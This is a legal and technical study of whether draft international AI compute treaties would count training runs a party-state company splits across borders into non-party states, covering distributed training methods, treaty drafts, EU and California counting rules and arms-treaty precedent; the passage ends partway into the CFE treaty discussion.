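# AI training runs that place part of their compute in states outside a compute agreement

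## What does it mean to place part of a training run outside a compute agreement?

A compute agreement is a proposed treaty that would limit or monitor the computation used to train artificial intelligence (AI) models. States that join it are party states, and all others are non-party states. Training sets a model's parameters, also called weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds to an input. A training run is the entire training process for one model, wherever the computers are located. Its size is usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP. One FLOP is one operation on numbers with a decimal part. Training a language model takes roughly six FLOP per parameter for each token of text (a token is a word or part of a word), so training a model with 100 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

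That arithmetic doesn't depend on where the chips are. A company in a party state can direct a single training run while keeping some of the computers at home and placing the others in a state that never joined. A treaty that counted only the compute used on its members' territory would miss part of the run. Whether the party state should answer for the whole run is a legal question, but the answer depends on some technical facts about how distant sites train one model together and who controls the result.

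### What the agreement would limit

Nobody can measure how dangerous a model is before it exists, so the proposals limit something that governments can observe in advance. The most capable models tend to come from the largest runs, and MIRI's *Summary* of verification methods accordingly treats training compute as a useful but imperfect proxy for capability. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit that argues for an international halt to the development of superintelligence.)

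Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the same institute, have written a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs alone. By the estimates they cite, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so the treaty would forbid new runs of a size that companies have already completed. They defend this limit as cautious because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous.

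A per-run limit is hard to police because inspecting a data centre doesn't reveal how many FLOP a run has used. Drafts therefore add rules about sites. Members would gather their AI chips into declared clusters, and clusters above a set size would be monitored. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, combine the two rules in a method they call compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, and verifiers check it, for instance by re-running a sample of the declared work. The operator then shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a prohibited run. This method depends on a complete list of chips, and chips in a non-party state are not on it.

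### No such agreement is in force

As of early December 2026, no treaty limits training compute, and recent diplomacy has not come close to producing one. After a summit in Washington in September, China and the United States agreed on a channel for AI-related incidents and an AI dialogue. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reported these among steps that fell short of a major breakthrough. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which followed on September 29, provides for internal safety controls, an oversight team and external audits, but nothing in it legally compels its signatories to act (Mahmood, 2026, *The AI accord leaves weapons out*).

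The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. President Trump said afterwards that they favoured "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what the phrase meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The most specific result was an understanding that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI, which the US Treasury secretary described in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither outcome concerns the size of training runs. A compute agreement is still only a proposal, and Scher and Abecassis's team conceded in 2025 that the political will for their draft did not exist.

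Even a successful agreement would probably begin with some states outside it. Under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a non-party state without that state's consent. A non-party state therefore need not register its chips, admit inspectors or stop a run of any size, and it can rent out its data centres without breaching the agreement. What a party state has promised about its own conduct abroad depends on the agreement's text, and drafts differ in how far they reach beyond members' borders.

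### Three ways for a run to escape the limit

A state that has joined the agreement might train in secret on chips hidden in its own territory. The agreement clearly applies in that case, since it covers the state, the territory and the chips, but the violation is hard to detect. Most work on verification addresses this situation. Scher and Thiergart, for example, frame their study around how the governments of the United States and China could check each other's compliance, and they discuss inspections, cameras, and chips that report their own location.

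A non-party state might instead run its own project, with its own researchers and for its own use, without breaching the agreement. The members can only make the project harder or more costly. An essay on non-party states from MIRI's technical governance team lists ways to do this: withholding chips and chipmaking machines, restricting trade, imposing sanctions and, in the extreme, sabotaging the project. Treaty lawyers would ask what the members may lawfully do to a non-party state.

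The rest of this study concerns runs in which the government or a company of a party state (the directing state) decides what is computed and receives the finished model, while some of the chips are in a non-party state (the host state). MIRI's essay briefly warns that members could secretly collaborate with non-members and move research to unmonitored places. Such runs pose a legal problem as much as a detection problem, because the directing state could admit everything and still argue that it kept to the limit at home.

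The definition depends on who decides what the run computes and who ends up with the model, so it excludes two similar cases. If a non-party's company rents chips inside a party state, the chips are on monitored territory and ordinary inspection should reach them. If a party's researchers emigrate to a non-party state with their plans and direct a run from there for a local owner, the run is a non-party project, whatever passports they hold. MIRI treats such emigration as a serious problem in its own right.

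Companies routinely rent data centres in other countries, and governments have begun to regulate this practice separately from the shipment of chips. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including, as AsiaOne reported, those in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power. Mahmood writes that most of China's computing power comes from US chips that were either smuggled or used remotely. These export controls reflect one government's policy towards a rival, and they don't settle how a treaty should count computing done abroad, but they do show that chips in one country are often used by people or companies from another.

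### How several sites train one model

In ordinary training, a computer feeds a small batch of text through the model, calculates which way to move each parameter to reduce the error (the gradient), and moves each one slightly that way. It repeats this step many thousands of times. To speed this up, developers give identical copies of the model to many groups of chips. Each group processes different text, and all the groups average their gradients after every step so that the copies stay identical. Averaging this often requires very fast links. In simulations Google DeepMind published in April 2026, training across eight data centres this way required 198 gigabits per second of bandwidth (Douillard 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo*).

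The methods that make distant sites practical relax the averaging. Most descend from DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. A node, meaning a group of AI chips at one site, works through a cycle:

1. Every node starts from the same parameters.
2. Each trains its own full copy on its own share of the text for a set number of steps, without contacting the others.
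3. Each works out how far its parameters have moved since the start of the cycle.
4. The coordinator averages these movements and applies the result to the shared parameters.
5. All nodes take over the new shared parameters and begin again.

With M nodes, starting parameters θ and parameters θₘ at node m after its local steps, the merge is

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θₘ), and then θ(new) = OuterOpt(θ, Δ).

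OuterOpt stands for an update rule. In its simplest form, it subtracts Δ, which leaves the plain average of the copies. If a parameter starts at 5.0 and nodes in two different countries move it to 4.6 and 4.4, the movements are 0.4 and 0.6, their average is 0.5, and both nodes continue from 4.5. DiLoCo reports better models with a rule that also carries forward some momentum from earlier merges.

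In the small example, once both nodes continue from 4.5, no part of that number belongs to either country, and every later step at either site builds on it. After hundreds of merges, every parameter of the model combines contributions from all the nodes. A lawyer can therefore establish how many operations a node performed, but not which part of the finished model it made.

Later versions loosened the coupling further. Streaming DiLoCo divides the parameters into fragments and merges one fragment at a time, which spreads out the traffic. Decoupled DiLoCo lets nodes proceed without waiting for one another. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which a central program, the syncer, collects fragments from whichever nodes are ready, gives more weight to those that have processed more text, updates the shared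 parameters and sends them back. If a node drops out, the syncer sets its weight to zero and continues. For the same eight simulated data centres, the required bandwidth fell from 198 to 0.84 gigabits per second. Douillard reports that, on real hardware, the team trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than twenty times faster than conventional synchronisation would have allowed. Accuracy averaged 64.1 per cent over a set of benchmarks, against 64.4 per cent for the conventional method.

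Nodes can also join partway through a run. In one experiment the team began with four nodes and at times raised the number to sixteen, holding total FLOP constant. Training finished in 62 per cent of the original time with no loss of quality on text. Douillard presents this as a way to use spare capacity "wherever it sits". A company could therefore have ordinary reasons to add a foreign site, such as idle chips or cheap electricity, and might not know at the start of the run how much of the work would be done abroad.

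The Google experiments all ran on one company's machines. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) tested the approach among strangers, training a model of 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens with at least 70 participants, who could join and leave freely over ordinary internet connections. Each participant trained alone for 20 minutes at a time, and exchanging and merging the updates then took 70 seconds on average, so the chips spent about 94.5 per cent of their time training. The finished model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6 per cent for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model trained conventionally on nearly twice as much text. It did somewhat worse than the Meta model on several other tests.

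Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, by the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token. It was the largest run of its type when Lidin and colleagues published in March 2026, but it reached only half of the limit in the MIRI draft. The experiments do not prove that a run several times over the limit would go as smoothly across a border. There is some reason to expect that it would, since Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that their method compared better with conventional training as models grew, although their comparisons stopped at 9 billion parameters. A state or a large company would also have better network links and more reliable sites than volunteers.

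### What crosses the border, and what can be done abroad

A foreign node needs a program, a share of the training text and the starting parameters. At two bytes per parameter, a model the size of Covenant-72B takes up about 144 gigabytes. At every merge, the node sends back its updates and receives either the merged parameters or the updates it needs to compute them.

Compression makes the updates much smaller than the model. In Covenant-72B, each participant sent 64 of every 4,096 values, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position, and kept the remainder to add to its next update. Each exchange took about 2 gigabytes, compared with 288 for a full update at 32 bits per value. Participants didn't need to connect to one another directly, because each left its update in commercial cloud storage for the others to fetch. Once the chips are in place, nothing physical has to move between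 the directing state and the host state during the run. Instructions and weights go out and updates come back, in volumes that are ordinary for commercial traffic.

So far the foreign work has been pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Developers follow it with shorter stages, called post-training, that can be divided between sites even more easily. One is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers to a set of problems, a program or another model scores them, and a training step makes the better answers more likely. Writing the answers can take a large part of the computation, and it can happen at a different site from the one that updates the weights. A site abroad can receive the current weights, use them to write answers, and send back the text.

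Generating synthetic data is even further removed from the training run. An existing model writes text that a different model later trains on. The text may be finished months before the run that uses it begins, and several runs may use the same text. The practice is fairly common. In the last phase of Covenant-72B's pre-training, for example, about a fifth of the text came from synthetic web pages.

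### Control, copies and the edge of "training"

The clearest technical fact bearing on the legal question is that someone coordinates the run. In Decoupled DiLoCo, the coordinator is the operator of the syncer. The syncer does so little arithmetic that it runs on ordinary processors without AI chips, so a rule that counted chips or FLOP by territory would give it no weight, even though every merge depends on it. The nodes also continually report to the syncer how many steps and tokens they have completed, so the coordinator could calculate the share of the work done in each state.

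A decentralised training run can still have a coordinator, even if no central node merges the updates. Some methods let nodes average with their neighbours instead of with a centre, and in Covenant-72B every participant performed the merge for itself. Dozens of independent owners supplied the compute for that run, but one team chose the model and the text, and its validator, a program that scored the updates, selected which ones counted in each round. The team also lengthened the training schedule when fewer participants turned up than planned, and reduced the size of the shared step from 1 to 0.65 when progress stalled late in the run. A company that rents its foreign nodes would have firmer control than this team had.

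Host states, by comparison, have little control over the run. A government can shut down the sites on its own soil, but in a loosely coupled run the other sites continue from the last merged parameters. The government cannot remove what its sites have already contributed, and it has no say over the other sites unless the directing company gives it one.

Hosting part of a training run gives the host access to the model. In DiLoCo and its descendants, each node trains a full copy, and the copies are identical or nearly identical after every merge. A site that generates answers for reinforcement learning also needs a complete, recent copy. A directing state that places work abroad therefore puts the weights within reach of the site's operator, the host government and anyone able to break in. This gives careful developers a reason to keep their best models at home. It also means that a divided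 run may give a capable model to a state outside the agreement, which is a separate concern from the size of the run.

Some training methods do not leave a full copy of the model at each site. *Agora* (2026) describes a model of 8.6 billion parameters that 330 contributing nodes, mostly with consumer-grade chips, trained over 40 days on 500 billion tokens. Its designers split the model into successive stages, so that a node could hold one stage and pass its intermediate results to the next. They had to compress those results about a hundredfold to send them over the internet quickly enough. The run used roughly 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, about a twentieth of the compute used for Covenant-72B. The larger published runs still usually keep a full copy at each site, but a treaty that defined participation as possession of the whole model would not cover runs that split it this way.

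Legal definitions will have most trouble with work that supports a training run without changing any parameters. Writing answers or synthetic text is technically inference, the use of a model that already exists. Agreements have good reason to permit inference, since people use AI through it, and verification proposals often try to distinguish it from training. Scher and Thiergart, for instance, consider capping the flow of data in and out of a group of chips at a level that allows text to pass but is too low for training updates. Such a cap would separate training from inference, but it could not show whether the text answers a customer or feeds a training run. This limitation matters more at sites in states outside the agreement, where inspectors have no right to ask what the text is for. Scher and Thiergart focus on pre-training and acknowledge that agreements may later have to cover inference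 and post-training.

### The running example

To compare the legal rules, suppose an agreement limits every training run to 10²⁴ FLOP, and state A has joined it but state N has not. A company in A designs a model, chooses the text, runs the merging and will own the result. It trains the model partly in its own data centre in A and partly on computers rented in N. N's government permits the rental but is not otherwise involved. The home share is the portion of the run computed in A, and the foreign share is the portion computed in N.

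| Part of the run | FLOP | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Home share, in A | 0.8 × 10²⁴ | 0.8 |
| Foreign share, in N | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 |
| Whole run | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 |

The whole run trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens, as in the opening calculation. If the nodes use a DiLoCo-type method, those in A process about 1.3 trillion tokens and those in N about 2.7 trillion, and every node ends with the same model. The run uses about five times as much compute as Covenant-72B and about half as much as gpt-oss-120B.

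An inspector who adds up the work of the chips in A finds 0.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and no violation. The share of the run done in N exceeds the limit by itself, but N never accepted the limit. The company's model has still had 2.4 times the permitted training compute. Whether A has broken the agreement depends on the agreement's counting rule, which sets how much of a run's FLOP is attributed to each state.

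The example leaves out the MIRI draft's lower threshold, under which A's authorities would have to approve and monitor any run above 10²² FLOP. With that threshold, they could not claim not to know about the share of the run in A, and they could notice that the data centre there was exchanging updates with somewhere else.

It also assumes that all the work in N is training. Suppose instead that the company uses 1.5 × 10²⁴ of the foreign FLOP to have an older model write synthetic text, and only 0.1 × 10²⁴ to adjust the new model's parameters. The compute that plainly counts as training then totals 0.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the limit, although the company has used as many chips for as long as before. A could defend itself on the definition of training alone, without addressing where the chips were.

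## What do the draft compute agreements say about computing in non-party states?

No compute agreement is in force, so this section can examine only drafts. The only binding international treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, opened for signature in September 2024 and sets no limit on training compute. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), the convention's risk framework deals with AI systems in general, not with the capabilities of general-purpose models.

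The drafts differ in what ties a training run to a party state. Some place the obligation on whoever conducts the run, one applies it mainly to the finished model, and others rely on control of the chips. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues is the fullest text. It has separate articles on training, chip clusters, the chip trade and research, and each applies differently to the company in the running example.

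### The ban on large runs

Under Article IV(1), each party agrees "to not conduct training runs above these thresholds" and not to permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to conduct them. The main threshold is 10²⁴ FLOP.

If A's government directed the run itself, the ban on conducting a run, in the first half of the clause, would apply to the full 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Neither the ban nor the definition of a training run in Article II(5) has a territorial limit. The definition covers any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, and computers in A and N that keep merging their updates are optimising one set of parameters. The definition doesn't mention processes spread over several states, but A would have to add words to it to treat the computing in each state as a separate run.

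In the running example, however, a company directs the run, so the result depends on the phrase "within its jurisdiction". Grammatically, the phrase modifies "entity". The company is in A, so on this reading A must stop it from conducting an oversized run anywhere. But a government that wanted a narrower duty could argue that the phrase refers to where the training happens. In that case, only the home share of 0.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP counts, and A has complied.

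MIRI's May 2026 summary of the draft lends some support to the narrower reading. In it, parties agree not to permit "such training within its jurisdiction", and the reporting duty covers runs "in a signatory's jurisdiction". Both phrases apply jurisdiction to the training, whereas the draft applies it to the developer. An informal summary carries little weight in interpretation, but this one shows that people close to the text can describe it either way.

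The full draft favours the reading that coverage depends on the developer rather than the location of the compute. Article I requires parties to prevent the development of superintelligence "within their borders and jurisdictions", and "jurisdictions" would be redundant if it meant only territory. Article VI, which does concern location, refers to "entities outside a Party State". Article IV therefore probably covers the run in the example, if A has legal authority over what its companies do abroad, which is a question of general international law.

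A breach of Article IV would also have consequences under Article I, in which parties promise not to develop superintelligence "by any means". Under Article II(2), any unauthorised development beyond the Article IV limits is presumed to aim at superintelligence, so A could not defend itself by showing that its company wanted an ordinary commercial model.

The text is weaker on work that supports training. Article II lists data generation among the "methods used to create frontier models" but leaves it out of the definition of a training run. In the version of the example where most of the foreign FLOP are used to generate synthetic text, those FLOP seem not to count, and the run is lawful on either reading of "jurisdiction". The definition includes reinforcement learning but does not specify whether the FLOP used to write answers count along with those used to update the weights.

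### The duty to report

Article IV(2) is harder for the company to avoid. A party must report any run above 10²² FLOP to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's proposed inspectorate, before the run begins. The home share alone is 80 times that size, so A has to report it even if jurisdiction means only territory.

The report must contain all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. For a DiLoCo-type run, complete code would include the procedure for merging updates from other nodes, and an attentive reader would ask where those nodes are. If A enters an estimate of 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, it has reported a prohibited run, and if it enters 0.8 × 10²⁴, it has treated part of a single merged process as a separate run, which the definition doesn't support.

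Inspectors from the United States and China, present at the training facility, must then approve the run in writing, and either country's inspectors can refuse. They also check that the code uses only techniques on a whitelist kept by the technical body. If that body leaves low-communication training methods off the whitelist, the home share cannot lawfully start, regardless of the run's total compute or who is responsible for N. This is probably the draft's surest obstacle to the example run as it stands.

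On the territorial reading, the company could avoid the duty by moving all the training to N and keeping only the merging program in A, where ordinary processors can run it. No training would then happen in A, so there would be nothing to report. Keeping the share of training done in A below 10²² FLOP would have the same effect, since runs of that size need no approval. On the reading that follows the developer, neither change would affect the duty.

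Dividing the work by stage would be less useful, because the draft caps post-training at 10²³ FLOP. A company that pre-trained its model in N could do at most that much post-training in A and would still have to submit its code and data to the inspectors.

Another clause, which has no territorial wording, requires a party that "discovers a training run above the designated thresholds" to report it and halt it. Read literally, this would oblige A to halt runs that N's government conducts for itself, which the drafters are very unlikely to have meant. The clause makes more sense when applied to a company in A, because A could shut down the home nodes and order the company to stop using the foreign ones.

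### Chip clusters that cross a border

Article V requires parties to place every large cluster of AI chips "within their jurisdiction" in a declared and monitored facility. A cluster is large if it exceeds 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Under Article II(16), chips form one cluster if they are in the same place, are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or are "networked to perform workloads together".

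By the last of these tests, the chips in A and N are a single cluster during the run. But the draft has no rule for clusters that cross a border, and A can't open a building in N to inspectors without N's consent, so Article V misses the chips in N. The wide definition does add to what A must declare at home. For example, ten H100s in A would normally be too few to declare, but once they work with a larger group in N, they are part of a covered cluster and A would have to declare them.

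Both shares require few chips. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at a realistic but optimistic rate, take 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP. At that rate, the foreign share requires about 190 H100s running for 100 days, and the home share about 95.

In April 2026 MIRI acknowledged that its draft handled distributed training poorly. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes an evader who secretly gathers thousands of chips into many small nodes, each below the size that requires registration. The draft already prohibited such networks, but if inspectors found one node, its owner could deny that it belonged to a network. MIRI's remedy was to add a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. Its simulations suggest that this change nearly doubles the evader's costs and requires five times as many nodes.

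This makes it harder to hide small nodes in states that register chips. It has no effect in N, where operators have no duty to register and can openly build clusters of any size.

### Selling chips and renting them

Article VI(4)(c) sets a "presumption of denial" for sales or transfers of AI chips to non-party states and to entities outside party states. How it applies to the example depends on how the chips came to be in N.

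If a data centre in N buys chips from a party state after the agreement takes effect, the clause applies, and the technical body would normally refuse the transfer. If the chips were already in N, or N obtained them from another non-party, no party has transferred anything. It is less clear whether the clause applies if the company in A ships its own chips to its own building in N, because the recipient is the same company, which is not an entity outside a party state. Article V(6) covers most of this gap by requiring parties to give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer, domestic or international, and wait for approval.

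The clause also has a drafting flaw. It begins "No Party sells or transfers", but parties are states, and companies sell nearly all AI chips. The draft describes export controls elsewhere, so its intention is clear enough, but negotiators would do better to use the phrase "any entity within its jurisdiction" from Article IV.

In the running example, the company rents computers that are already in N. No chip moves or changes owner, so Article VI does not cover the run.

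*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals by type. It lists export controls on AI chips in three of them: the MIRI draft, the earlier study by Scher and Thiergart, and a 2025 proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues for a "pause button" on AI training. It lists restrictions on cloud access for non-parties only in the MIRI draft, which might suggest that the draft deals with rental separately from chip exports.

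That credit is generous, because the restriction appears only in the commentary on Article VI, where Scher and colleagues suggest that parties could add it "if need be". It would stop a company in N from renting chips in A, where inspectors can already watch them. It would not stop a company in A from renting chips in N, and no article does. One added sentence would close this gap, which matters more for the running example than any detail of the export rules.

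### Assisting banned research

Article VIII(4), the clause with the widest reach, forbids parties to "assist, encourage, or share" banned research. The listed forms of assistance include funding, procuring, hosting, supervising and providing controlled chips. The clause has no territorial limit. The commentary applies it to a company in one jurisdiction that hires an employee in a second to operate chips in a third, and concludes that each state is responsible for preventing the activities within its own jurisdiction.

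That is very close to the running example, but Article VIII covers the example only if two conditions are met. First, the technical body must have classified the work as banned. It may instead classify restricted research as controlled, in which case parties monitor it and let it continue. Second, the work must be research. Article VIII(1) restricts distributed training methods "that would enable ASI development outside of monitored facilities" (ASI is artificial superintelligence), along with methods optimised to evade the FLOP thresholds. A company that invents such a method is doing research, but one that trains a model with a method Google published in 2023 may only be using it. It is therefore unclear whether Article VIII covers the example, and the decision would largely be up to the technical body.

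The contrast with Article IV could also hurt the case against A. The drafters provided for work divided between jurisdictions in the research article but not in the article on training, and A's lawyers could argue that the omission was deliberate. Other parties could reply that drafters so concerned with research across borders can't have meant to ignore training across borders. The second argument fits the draft's purpose better, but a careful drafter would settle the point in the text.

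### What MIRI proposes to do about non-parties

In its essay on non-party states, MIRI relies mainly on Article VIII(4) to address the risk of research moving abroad. The essay says the duty not to assist would bind parties "and their persons" and would still apply to them abroad. But the article names only parties, so each state would have to pass a law extending the duty to its citizens and companies.

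The essay's other answers deal with the supply of chips. Without replacements, non-parties' existing chips would wear out or become obsolete, and monitoring would keep non-parties from training remotely on the coalition's chips. Import bans on AI services from non-party states would make staying outside less profitable. None of these answers includes a rule for counting FLOP that a party's company computes abroad. MIRI seems to expect too few chips to remain outside the coalition for such a rule to matter.

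If that expectation failed, the parties could turn to Article XII, which permits action against any state or other actor, party or not, on credible evidence of work towards superintelligence that breaches the agreement's limits. Sanctions and asset restrictions come first, and cyber or military action against the hardware is a last resort. The coalition could therefore act against the data centre in N without deciding whether A was responsible for the run. That would be far harsher for N, which has not joined the agreement, than a ruling against A.

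A dispute about A's responsibility would go to the Executive Council, which decides by consensus and whose initial members are the United States and China. When one party raises a concern about another, the other has five days to explain itself. But if A were one of the two initial members, the Council could not find it in breach without its consent, so A could prevent the doubt over "jurisdiction" from being resolved.

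### How other drafts make the link

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is a related text on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book which argues that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. The treaty's drafters state that they are not well versed in international law. Its training article has the same wording on conduct and jurisdiction, so the same doubt arises, but two differences affect the example. The treaty restricts all research on "distributed or decentralized training methods", whether or not the research is connected to superintelligence. Its Executive Council has 15 members and decides most matters by majority, so other states could outvote A on what the treaty means. But inspections before training are weaker, because the agency's silence for 30 days counts as approval unless it has asked for more time.

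*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would instead have each party prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP. In the running example, the finished model is over that cap. Once it comes back to A, the company possesses it and presumably means to use it, and A must forbid both. Nobody has to decide who conducted the part of the training in N. This looks like the neatest solution in any of the drafts, but it depends on establishing how much computing went into a finished model, including computing that no inspector saw. The ban on possession would also do little if the company left the model in N and sold access from there to customers in other non-party states.

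Miotti's text also defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Developers now do most of their training at 16 bits or fewer, so a literal count could be close to zero. The MIRI draft avoids this problem by counting the 16-bit equivalent or the total operations in the format the developer used, whichever is higher.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would not use "their" most advanced chips for excessively risky training runs, and they would withhold such chips from states that did not accept international safeguards. Chips that the company owned in N would plausibly count as A's under this rule, but chips it rented from an owner in N would not, so the rule would not cover the example. The national regulation that Belfield would build first is wider, since it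 is meant to cover systems trained in a state's territory "or by companies headquartered in its territory".

Belfield compared a country that offered unregulated computing to a tax haven, calling it a "compute haven", and expected members to refuse it chips. He thought the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, both large importers, might resent such limits. He also conceded that significant advances in distributed training would weaken the case for his scheme, which assumed that the largest runs would stay in a few huge, visible sites.

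The proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues relies on technology inside the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists its tools as FLOP caps, chip registries and offline licensing, under which a chip stops working unless its owner obtains a fresh licence. Such a lock would still work in a chip moved to N, even without N's cooperation. But the same survey found that the proposals depend on mechanisms that are not yet good enough for governance, and older chips have no such lock.

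Two further proposals from 2025, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre, would require developers to have a licence and to get approval before training. The table compares all the proposals by the features that matter for a run divided between A and N. Its last two rows draw on the classification by Koopmanschap and Barten, who did not address legal questions.

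| Draft | What links a run to a party state | Does it matter where the chips are? | What parties deny to non-party states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | The state conducts the run, or permits an entity "within its jurisdiction" to do so | Unclear for the limit on runs; yes for clusters and inspections | AI chips and chipmaking equipment, by presumption; cloud access only as an option |
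| If Anyone Builds It | The state conducts the run, or permits an entity "within its jurisdiction" to do so | Unclear for the limit on runs; yes for clusters | AI chips and chipmaking equipment, by presumption |
| Miotti | Someone under the state's authority develops, possesses or uses the model | Not for possession or use of the model; yes for reports on hardware | Models above the cap; no rule on chips |
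| Belfield | Members use "their" chips | Less than who owns them | Large quantities of the most advanced chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | The chip needs a licence to work | Not for chips with a working lock | AI chips and chipmaking equipment |
| *A Narrow Path*; Aguirre | The developer needs a licence and prior approval | Depends on which developers need a licence | No export controls on AI chips |

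Al Ramiah and colleagues would prohibit runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, while the two proposals in the last row would prohibit only those above 10²⁷. The example run would be within all three limits even if every FLOP counted, so a company would have reason to divide its work between states only for much larger models.

### Two laws that already count training compute

Legislators have also had to write counting rules for laws that regulate companies. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The provider must then notify the European Commission and meet extra safety duties. Recital 111, which explains the rule, includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning in the total. The version of the example that uses synthetic text to escape the MIRI draft would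 therefore count in full, at 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is still below the Act's threshold.

The Act places duties on providers that put a model on the EU market, wherever the providers are established and wherever the chips are. It covers a model trained entirely in N if the provider offers it in Europe, but it may not cover a model trained in Europe solely for use elsewhere.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, but the counting rule doesn't mention synthetic data. The law defines a frontier developer as a person who has "trained, or initiated the training of" such a model, and the definition sets no condition on where the computers are. That wording would fit the company in the running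 example, which started the run and directed it from A while most of the arithmetic took place in N.

Both laws thus count compute by model, without dividing the total by territory. They don't need to divide it because they place their duties directly on a company, which stays the same wherever it computes. A compute agreement would place its duties on states, so its drafters must also specify which state is responsible for the company's total.

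## Did earlier arms treaties apply to weapons kept outside the territory they covered?

Arms treaties that limited a state's conduct have generally applied wherever the state acted, but those that limited the weapons in a stated area have generally not applied outside it. Governments have exploited this by moving weapons, or work on weapons, elsewhere. None of these cases involved computing, but the negotiators faced the same uncertainty that surrounds the phrase "within its jurisdiction" in the MIRI draft.

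### What the law of treaties assumes

Where a treaty's text leaves a point open, general rules apply, most of them set out in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). Article 26 obliges parties to perform a treaty "in good faith". Article 31 also requires good faith in interpreting it, starting from the ordinary meaning of the words in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. Under Article 29, a treaty binds each party in respect of its entire territory unless the parties intended otherwise. Article 34 keeps a compute agreement from binding N.

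Article 29 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties stops a state from quietly exempting one of its provinces from a treaty, but it doesn't release the state from its obligations abroad. A government could read the article as doing so, and some governments raised this worry about an early version in the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties*, the text from which states later negotiated the Convention. In 1966 the Commission, a United Nations body of jurists, responded by narrowing the article to cover only how a treaty applies inside a party's territory. It deliberately left out application abroad because of the "delicate problems" involved.

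Whether a treaty duty applies abroad depends on how the treaty frames it. If a treaty forbids a state to test a weapon, testing it in a foreign desert is still a violation, because the ban concerns what the state does. But a state limited to a thousand tanks in a named region can keep its surplus tanks elsewhere and still comply. Duties to inspect factories or restrain private companies are harder to extend abroad, since a state needs legal authority to carry them out and usually has much less of it there.

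Human rights law offers a partial exception. Levy and Paoletta (2025), in *International Law Perspectives Regarding Territorial and Extraterritorial Human Rights Obligations*, explain that duties normally confined to a state's jurisdiction can extend to territory it effectively controls. In the running example, State A controls no territory in N. Its company controls some rented computers there, and treating that as control of territory would greatly extend the principle.

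The other parties have a better argument from the duty to perform treaties in good faith. The International Law Commission cited interwar judgments on the protection of minorities, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a ban on discrimination had to work in fact as well as in law, so states could not evade it by applying the words literally. The Commission also considered adding an express duty not to frustrate a treaty's object and purpose, but left it out because it thought good faith already included it. A government that helped its company split a training run across borders to keep the domestic part under the limit would have difficulty showing that it had acted in good faith.

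But according to the same commentary, interpreters may not revise a treaty or read into it something it does not contain. Good faith can resolve a doubtful phrase such as "within its jurisdiction", but it probably can't remove a boundary that the parties wrote into the text, which was the difficulty NATO governments faced in 1990.

### The weapons beyond the Urals

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in Paris on 19 November 1990, set equal limits for NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. Each side could keep 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles and a fixed number of aircraft and helicopters, and had to destroy or convert the excess. The limits applied only to weapons in Europe, as far east as the Ural Mountains.

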